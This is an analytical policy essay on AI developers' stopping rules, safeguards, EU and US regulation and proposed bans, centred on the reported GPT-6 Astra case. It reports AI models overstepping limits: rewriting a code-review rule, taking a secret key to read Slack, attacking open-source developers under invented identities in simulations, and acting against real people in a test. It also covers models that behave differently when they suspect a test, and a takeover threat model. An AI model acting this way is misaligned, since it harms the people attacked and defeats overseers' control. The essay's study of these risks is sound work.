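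Developers have a good reason to hesitate over banning general abilities. Meta points out that a model that finds security flaws helps both attackers who exploit them and defenders who repair them. Hacking ability is therefore more like phosgene, which industry needs, than like sarin. This argument against a ban is much weaker for a model that can carry out every step of making a biological weapon without human help. Some of the underlying skills are useful for drug research, but few people need a model that combines all of them with access to dangerous materials and equipment. A company could refuse that combination without giving up all biology capabilities, much as the smallpox rules forbid laboratories to assemble the virus but let them work with small fragments.

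### Who judges whether safeguards are enough

Critics accept that companies need some discretion but object that companies judge their own work against vague standards. On AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls version 2 clearly better than the first but still "totally inadequate", especially for the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. It also objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Two reviewers could disagree about whether the same test results show a sufficiently small risk, and nothing in the text would settle it. The phrase "acceptable levels" in Google's and Meta's frameworks has the same weakness.

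Companies reply that a fixed list of controls would soon be out of date. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but warns against treating them as "a definitive checklist". Google says it cannot always predict what future models will need, so it may choose the safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold. Meta likewise calls its safeguards adaptive. They are right, because a list from 2023 would have included little about containing models that can break out of a test environment, and a company could follow it to the letter while missing the real danger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that version 2 strengthened the requirements for what it means in practice to sufficiently minimise a risk.

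The reply deals with fixed controls, but the critics mostly want a fixed result. HSE publishes the yearly chance of death it regards as unacceptable, without telling every factory which guards to install. An AI company could similarly leave its methods open and state how often safeguards may fail, how long skilled attackers must try to defeat them, or how confident reviewers must be. The failure rate is hard to estimate for rare catastrophes, which is why Koessler and colleagues did not want risk estimates alone to decide the matter. The other two are easier because a company can set the length of a test and the confidence it requires.

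Meta's published thresholds provisionally rate a model as high risk if it solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each. That rating stands until harder tests are complete. Meta also sets standards for safeguards. For example, it requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test that includes information useful for making biological weapons. The requirement drops to 40% under a typical set of attacks designed to get round the safeguards.

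Outsiders can check a standard this specific and see that it is low, which they couldn't do if Meta had promised only "sufficient" safeguards. A model that barely met the standard could give unsafe answers to 60% of the prompts in an attack. If repeated attempts were independent, someone who tried three times would get at least one unsafe answer about 94% of the time. A single unsafe answer is far from enough to produce a weapon, and Meta says it also requires other evidence and may raise the standard for more capable models.

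Someone other than the developer could also judge the risks and safeguards. In 2023 OpenAI promised that qualified, independent auditors would check its risk ratings and the safeguards behind them, at intervals set by its advisory group. The commitment in version 2 is more conditional. OpenAI will work with outside testers on its safeguards if it decides that a release warrants this and if high-quality testers are available. Their findings go to the same advisory group and to the leaders who decide on the release.

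## What happened when models reached the highest danger levels?

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical, the level at which its framework requires a halt to development. On 7 August 2026, the company warned that Astra might have reached that level for hacking. It released the model on 3 September, after pausing some training and adding safeguards. OpenAI published considerable evidence during this process, so the case shows how a developer's stopping rule works under pressure.

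### From warning to release

OpenAI was already tightening its controls before it rated Astra. The attack on Hugging Face, which Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026) dates to July, did not involve Astra. In response to the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let the work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

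On 6 August, OpenAI's staff concluded from new tests that they could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, continued the rest, and began monitoring all work in which the model acted as an agent.

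On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and that many other Astra projects had not yet resumed. It restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, but some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released Astra two days later.

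### How dangerous was Astra?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes several tests of the model's hacking ability. In one, ExploitBench, a model has to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warned that the model may have seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one, and used that instead.

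OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

The expert-led tests are stronger evidence because they came closest to a real attack. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, standard research tools, and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page from controlling the rest of the computer. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to it. Astra also took less than 12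 hours to find a way for an ordinary user of the operating system to gain full control.

Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases through previously unknown flaws. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

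The Critical level refers to attacks on "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI's expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. The company seems to have rated the model cautiously, which was sensible because a test shows only what a model did with the time and tools it had, and attackers may find better ways to use it.

Another result bears directly on whether OpenAI could contain Astra during development. The company set 22 challenges based on software like that in its own internal systems, and nearly all of them involved unknown flaws. Astra succeeded at 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol at one. OpenAI points out that further barriers surround this software, but the software itself was clearly a much weaker barrier against Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol.

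### How good were the safeguards?

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking something without being asked. Astra did much better than its predecessor on OpenAI's own tests for both risks. OpenAI ran these tests without the extra filters and monitors it runs alongside its released models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused hacking requests designed to defeat its safety training | 59% | 91.5% |
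| Attacked a "honeypot", a forbidden target planted by the testers | 56% | 0% |
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked its action | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 cases | 34 cases |

The refusal rates probably make Astra look somewhat safer than it is, because OpenAI generated the requests by attacking earlier models, so they targeted those models' weaknesses. Half of the requests came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes the improvement more convincing. Four private companies also tried to defeat the complete system, with more information than an ordinary attacker would have, and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI itself found new methods of getting help with writing attacks,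 and added protections against them. It expects there will always be some methods that work across many kinds of request, so it aims to make them take a lot of time and resources to find.

Much of the protection also comes from limiting access. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a small demonstration attack. It completed 92% for vetted security professionals in a programme called Daybreak Blue, who need such attacks to check whether a flaw is real. Someone who took over a trusted account could therefore get much more help than an ordinary user, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards for everyone else might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

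The honeypot test grew out of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test its models had been attempting when the attack happened, and hid a second, easier target in the computer systems around each task. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone even if it cannot solve the task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after it in more than half of its attempts, and Astra never did.

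A critical review on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that a sudden drop to zero is a bad sign because Astra probably recognised the trap and predicted it would be caught. It says a drop of 50% to 75% would have been more reassuring. This standard is hard to accept as it stands because it would count nearly perfect behaviour against any model, though a model that recognises a possible test may behave differently when it detects no monitoring. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the test involved only two planted services and could not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

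The coding result is less favorable but probably more informative, because the tasks came from OpenAI's ordinary internal work. Astra's 34 serious cases amount to about 0.06% of the tasks, or roughly 630 per million. In one case, a rule allowed only reviewed code to go live, and Astra rewrote the rule to make an exception. In another, it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

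OpenAI also monitors Astra while it works. Automated detectors examine the model's internal activity, and more thorough systems investigate anything suspicious. For the most serious alerts inside the company, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated in August that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

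### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra a different temptation and got a worse result. An incident in July had given AISI a practical reason to run this test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions.

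AISI tested Astra in a simulation where nothing real was at risk. The model had to solve a difficult hacking challenge at which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked the developers of open-source software unrelated to the challenge. It wrote malicious code and submitted it to their projects. It also invented identities to deceive the developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust.

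Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often asked for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

The main uncertainty is that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its choices. AISI also found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research in a separate test. Even so, the simulated attacks weaken the reassurance from the honeypot, since Astra resisted one kind of forbidden target and attacked another. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best keeps to what its developers and users intend. That may be true on average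 but not for this kind of attack.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI's framework called for a halt until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. In August it paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the plan as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place.

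OpenAI confirmed the rating four days after it restarted its largest run. In August the rating was still only a possibility, so OpenAI could argue that the rule did not strictly apply yet. But if the rule applies only to confirmed ratings, a company can do most of its risky training before it confirms one. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on the possibility, and a revised framework should require companies to do so.

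OpenAI specified new controls before the restart, including isolated computer environments, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all its tool use, and behavioural tests the model had to pass before staff could use it. Since the framework only requires OpenAI to specify safeguards, the company probably complied with the rule as written for the work that continued.

Outsiders cannot tell whether these controls meet a Critical standard, because OpenAI has not published one. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and senior leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient using a fuller internal report, which OpenAI withheld partly because it could help attackers. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework during the pause, so it was writing the standard while deciding whether Astra met it.

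### A working system or a short delay?

Supporters of OpenAI's approach can point out that the company disclosed the possible rating within a day, although the news invited criticism and delayed a product. It accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", strengthened its safeguards and kept Astra's strongest abilities from most users. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. A conditional pause has not failed just because it was short.

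Critics can reply that the outcome was never in doubt, because OpenAI had said by 10 August that it would eventually release Astra, before it had finished testing the model or the safeguards. The longest pause of known length, which stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks, was a response to an accident, the Hugging Face attack, rather than to an early warning from the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* doubted that such a pause would survive commercial pressure, noting that Anthropic had dropped a similar pledge in February.

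Events after the pause also support the critics. The LessWrong review quotes OpenAI's disclosure that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August, the day the large run restarted, and that the model's performance was "unprecedented". Within eight days, a large group of agents running on that model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The reviewer concluded that if so little training can produce a model a generation ahead of Astra, pauses of a few weeks "are not going to end up meaning very much".

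The evidence shows that OpenAI can carry out a conditional pause and that its staff used the time to improve the safeguards, but not that the company could have refused to release Astra. To show that, OpenAI would have had to state in advance which test result would block release, and then abide by it. It published no such result, so a reader of the system card cannot tell whether 60 attacks in 499 runs of the AISI simulation was close to OpenAI's limit, far below it, or not covered by any limit.

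### What else developers held back in 2026

Anthropic limited access to its most capable models. In April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive security work, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again only to selected organisations, and the US government helped write the rules for access to the model's biology capabilities.

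Limiting access lasts longer than OpenAI's pause did, and it gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have similar tools. But it works only against misuse by outsiders. AISI was the kind of trusted organisation that such a programme admits, and Mythos 5 still acted against real people during AISI's tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic believed its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both limiting or slowing some releases, but that "neither is stopping".

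On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

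This comes closer than the Astra case to a judgement that a risk is unmitigable, but it is a report of what employees believe, and neither company had announced a decision. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but also that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic is right, because a model that is hard to control endangers the company's own staff and computer systems first.

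Anthropic and OpenAI have also held back discoveries their models helped make. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, announced that they had restricted access to findings about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team. In the statement, the companies promised new safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks on cryptography, but they did not announce a pause.

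Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until the people responsible have fixed it, and the same reasoning applies here. The secrecy can end once organisations have moved to stronger cryptography, because the findings will have lost most of their value to attackers. Until then, restricting the findings protects people only if nobody else makes the same discovery. That is harder to count on than it was with the bird flu experiments of 2011, because another developer's model could reach the same result without seeing the original work.

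## What can governments forbid, and what do campaigners want forbidden?

Developers can reverse their own decisions to pause training or restrict access, but a law can bind a company that disagrees with it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a short list of uses whatever safeguards a company offers, but it allows the most capable general-purpose models as long as their developers assess and reduce the risks.

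### Banned uses in the European Union

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the banned practices, which include:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to the same effect;
- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them unfairly as a result;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone;
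- collecting face images in bulk from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
- inferring emotions at work or in schools;
- live face recognition by police in public places.

These bans took effect in February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An employer cannot keep using a system that reads workers' emotions, even if it is accurate and its records are secure. The exceptions depend on what the system is for. Emotion recognition is lawful for medical or safety reasons, and police may use live face recognition to look for kidnap victims, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes.

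Like the general purpose criterion for chemicals, most of Article 5 restricts what people do with a technology and leaves the technology legal. It doesn't apply to a language model that could rate citizens until someone builds or uses a scoring system with it. The article is therefore a weak precedent for banning a capability.

A 2026 amendment comes a little closer. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to ban AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The version Parliament adopted in March exempted systems with effective measures to stop users from making such images. Without a similar exemption, the ban could have covered ordinary image generators, which have many legitimate uses. The same agreement postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants,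 but left the duties for the most capable general-purpose models largely unchanged.

### When the remaining risk is unacceptable

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply.

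The Code requires each company to decide in advance what risk it will accept, using measurable tiers and a safety margin. The company may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must:

1. withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary;
2. add safeguards;
3. assess the risks again before proceeding.

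This is the same loop that Koessler and colleagues drew, and it also has no step for a company that has run out of safeguards. But the company may not proceed while the risk is unacceptable, so in practice an unmitigable risk would stop the model permanently. The rule also covers development, where several voluntary company frameworks are weaker. Its main weakness is that the company still sets the acceptable level of risk, although the Commission's AI Office receives the company's reasoning and can challenge it.

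Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties itself. Article 93 of the Act lets it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand new safeguards only if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, but Article 93 requires only that a withdrawal be necessary and appropriate. The Commission may negotiate first, and if the developer offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

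The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could remove a model from sale in Europe but would struggle to stop a training run. A recall also could not retrieve copies of a model whose weights the developer had already published.

### What the American states require

Some American legislators wanted a firmer rule than Europe's. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. While the bills that followed were still under debate, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that they emphasized transparency more and liability less.

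California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and send summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models to the state. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines reach $1 million per violation. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Under both California's and New York's laws, this harm must come from a single incident, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by FPF, a technology policy think tank.

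SB 53 doesn't let officials block a model, but it makes a company's promises legally binding. If a developer writes in its framework that it will halt at a certain capability and then carries on, California can fine it. The developer can avoid the fine by changing the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's legislature tried again to include a ban. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments, which became law in March 2026, removed the ban. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers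 to publish and follow a safety framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new state office will oversee it.

Illinois has also passed such a law. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by CSIS, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, describes an emerging consensus on this approach. The agreement extends to telling the public about a dangerous model, but not to giving anyone the power to forbid it.

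### Three proposals in Congress

The federal government already delays releases without a licensing law. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI gave only selected partners access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then released it widely once the Trump administration agreed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI's cooperation was not entirely voluntary, because the company had seen the government use export controls against Anthropic. Informal pressure can work quickly, but outsiders cannot check the officials' evidence or appeal to a published standard.

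Three proposals would put such a power into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. As they stood in December, none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who could block a model | At what stage | On what finding |
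|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | Development, release or internal use | It presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| MONITOR Act | The federal government, by withholding approval | Before release | None is needed to delay a model, since release requires approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Secretary of Commerce | Before release, or at once in an emergency | It seems unacceptably dangerous, or poses a serious and immediate danger |

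Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the first version of the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. The first version would have overridden state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Trahan has since removed that clause, and Obernolte is no longer a sponsor. The July text, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), contains two tests of risk.

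The first test is for routine inspections. The largest developers would have to hire licensed private inspectors, who would check whether the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk with its safeguards in place. In a made-up example, a model worth $200 billion a year could pass with a 10% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $100 billion a year. HSE does not allow this kind of trade for risks in its top band.

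The second test, for emergency orders, leaves benefits out. The Secretary could suspend development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". "Impending" covers a risk that has yet to arise, but the definition sets no time limit, so the Secretary would have to judge how close the risk must be. The order must describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, but the Secretary could issue it even if no such action existed. This provision is the clearest in any of these laws and bills for a risk that no safeguard can fix.

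The order would not last long, though. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and each renewal would require a fresh finding. Keeping a model suspended for three years would take about a dozen renewals. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met its conditions or the risk had passed, and the developer could challenge it at a hearing and in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. Short orders protect companies from a careless or vindictive official, but they suit sudden emergencies better than capabilities that remain dangerous.

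Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise the administration's current practice. Under this licensing system, a model would stay unreleased while officials were unsure about it, whereas under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power it would stay available until the Secretary found a danger. Approval before release does little about a model that is dangerous during training or inside the company.

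The SAFE AI Act would reach further into companies by placing government evaluators inside them to test models before they are used internally or released. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could make companies respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep people meaningfully involved in AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would be a red line on a capability, although the draft leaves the decision to officials.

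In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the three sponsors, described the emergency power as "targeted" at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. By comparison, OpenAI released Astra in 2026 less than four weeks after first warning about it. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will also lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

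### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants the government to be able to block risky training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves without people, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under the last of these, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has delayed some training.

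Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This promise of a categorical stop would be more useful if Anthropic named the evidence that would change its mind.

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The term describes companies shaping regulation to suit themselves, for example by supporting rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

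Some evidence supports this suspicion. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent. But the draft suggests that Anthropic was trying to avoid strict rules, which is a different complaint from Sacks's, and the November plan is stricter. Lawmakers could also protect small competitors by exempting them. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, requires only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire inspectors. Amodei's motives matter less than whether Congress writes the rules itself and gives the power to block to someone the companies do not control.

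### What campaigners want banned

Campaigners for prohibition want governments to decide in advance that some AI should not exist. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with strong enforcement. Governments had not done so by early December 2026.

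The call leaves the choice of lines to governments, but its organisers suggest examples. Some are uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or run mass surveillance, which a government could ban much as Article 5 bans social scoring. Others concern what a system can do, such as copying itself without permission or preventing people from shutting it down. Banning these would give up little of value, because hardly anyone needs an AI system that people cannot shut down. But a developer can produce such behaviour unintentionally, so a law would have to specify how to test for it. AISI's experience with Astra shows how hard it is to interpret test results when a model suspects that it is in a simulation.

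The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released in October 2025, is much more ambitious. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Its early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The prohibition would remain until two conditions were met:

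- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
- "strong public buy-in".

Better safeguards could in principle meet the first condition, so the statement proposes something closer to a very demanding conditional pause than a permanent ban. The second condition is consent, which engineering cannot provide. A population might reasonably refuse a technology that experts consider safe if it would put most people out of work or leave a few companies with enormous power. Neither condition has a stated test, such as how many experts make a consensus or whether buy-in means a poll, a vote or a treaty, so Alta Charo's warning about moratoriums without clear criteria for ending them applies here too.

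### The argument that there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most forceful argument for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s. Their argument is about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend.

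Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how developers make modern AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and nobody can read the resulting goals from the numbers. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere. They compare this to evolution, which favoured humans who sought out energy-rich food, yet produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners with no energy in them.

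A superintelligent system with goals of its own would probably have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and taking them could cause human extinction even if the system didn't hate anyone. It would also have reason to expect resistance, so it might behave well until it could win.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the risk unmitigable because engineers can watch an AI fail and repair it, as they normally do with a technology, only while it is too weak to overpower them. The alignment method must then work on the first system that is strong enough, under conditions nobody could fully test beforehand, and a failure leaves nobody to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but often cannot repair after launch.

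They predict catastrophe from anything like current methods and current understanding, though they do not claim that alignment is impossible in principle. Their argument therefore combines two of the meanings of "unmitigable" set out earlier: nobody knows an adequate safeguard, and nobody could show in time that a proposed one works. It resembles the case against mirror bacteria, where a first accident might also be permanent. But the biologists could study separate mirror molecules and reason from known chemistry, whereas how training methods shape an AI system's eventual goals is much less well understood.

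Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty banning further progress towards superintelligence. Governments would move powerful AI chips into monitored data centres, and the two suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. They would also outlaw research into more efficient AI methods, and they accept that countries might have to use force against a data centre that violated the treaty.

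### Could gradual testing be enough?

In a review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that it relies too heavily on a sudden jump from weak to overwhelmingly powerful systems. If abilities grow in smaller steps, developers can study each generation, correct what goes wrong and use trusted models to help check the next. They also have advantages over evolution, since they can choose the training data, run many experiments and look inside the model.

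The tests of Astra give this reply some support, since the model did not attack the kind of forbidden target its predecessor had often attacked. But it still attacked outside developers in some of AISI's simulated runs, so fixing one failure did not fix a related one.

Yudkowsky and Soares can also answer that, however small the steps, there must be a first system that could successfully take control, and no earlier system faced that choice. This is true, but it does not show how likely the method is to fail at that point. A small step from a well-understood system is much less dangerous than a large one. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the size of the last step. Rules that slow development, such as Amodei's waiting period or the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth, are meant to keep that step small. They would help only if researchers used the extra time to learn something that also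 applied to the stronger system.

### Is superintelligence too vague to ban?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, has dismissed calls like the Statement on Superintelligence as too vague to turn into policy. The statement's definition of superintelligence, a system that outperforms everyone at nearly everything, is clear enough for conversation. But a regulator could confirm that a system meets it only after a developer had built the system, so a ban on development needs a measure that applies earlier.

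Supporters of a ban have proposed limits on computing power. A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Inspectors could check that limit without defining superintelligence, which answers the objection that a ban would be too vague. But the limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold, so it would also prohibit new models no more capable than many that people already use every day. A higher limit would spare more useful models but leave less room for error, because better methods let developers get more capability from the same computing power. The draft also restricts research for this reason.

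### What a ban would give up

The rules that have held best mostly concern things with little peaceful use, such as nerve agents and smallpox. Supporters of superintelligence, by contrast, expect it to cure diseases, speed up science and reduce poverty. Amodei gives these benefits as one reason to reject a pause.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, goes further in a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will eventually die, so if superintelligence could greatly extend life, even a high chance of catastrophe might be worth accepting. But the calculation counts only people who already exist. Including the future generations that extinction would prevent makes the gamble look far worse. Building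 superintelligence would also impose the risk on people who would not choose to take it.

Campaigners reply that more specialised AI could deliver many of the benefits without the danger. Results from 2026 partly support both sides. The model that solved a Millennium Prize problem was a general one, which suggests that a ban on stronger general systems would prevent real discoveries. But it was not superintelligent, so systems below the proposed limit can also produce remarkable results. The Statement on Superintelligence allows for lifting the ban, so the ban would delay most of the benefits of superintelligence rather than eliminate them. People who die waiting for a cure would still miss those benefits. More than 60 million people die each year, though nobody knows how many of them superintelligence could save.

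## How would the same AI capability fare under each set of rules?

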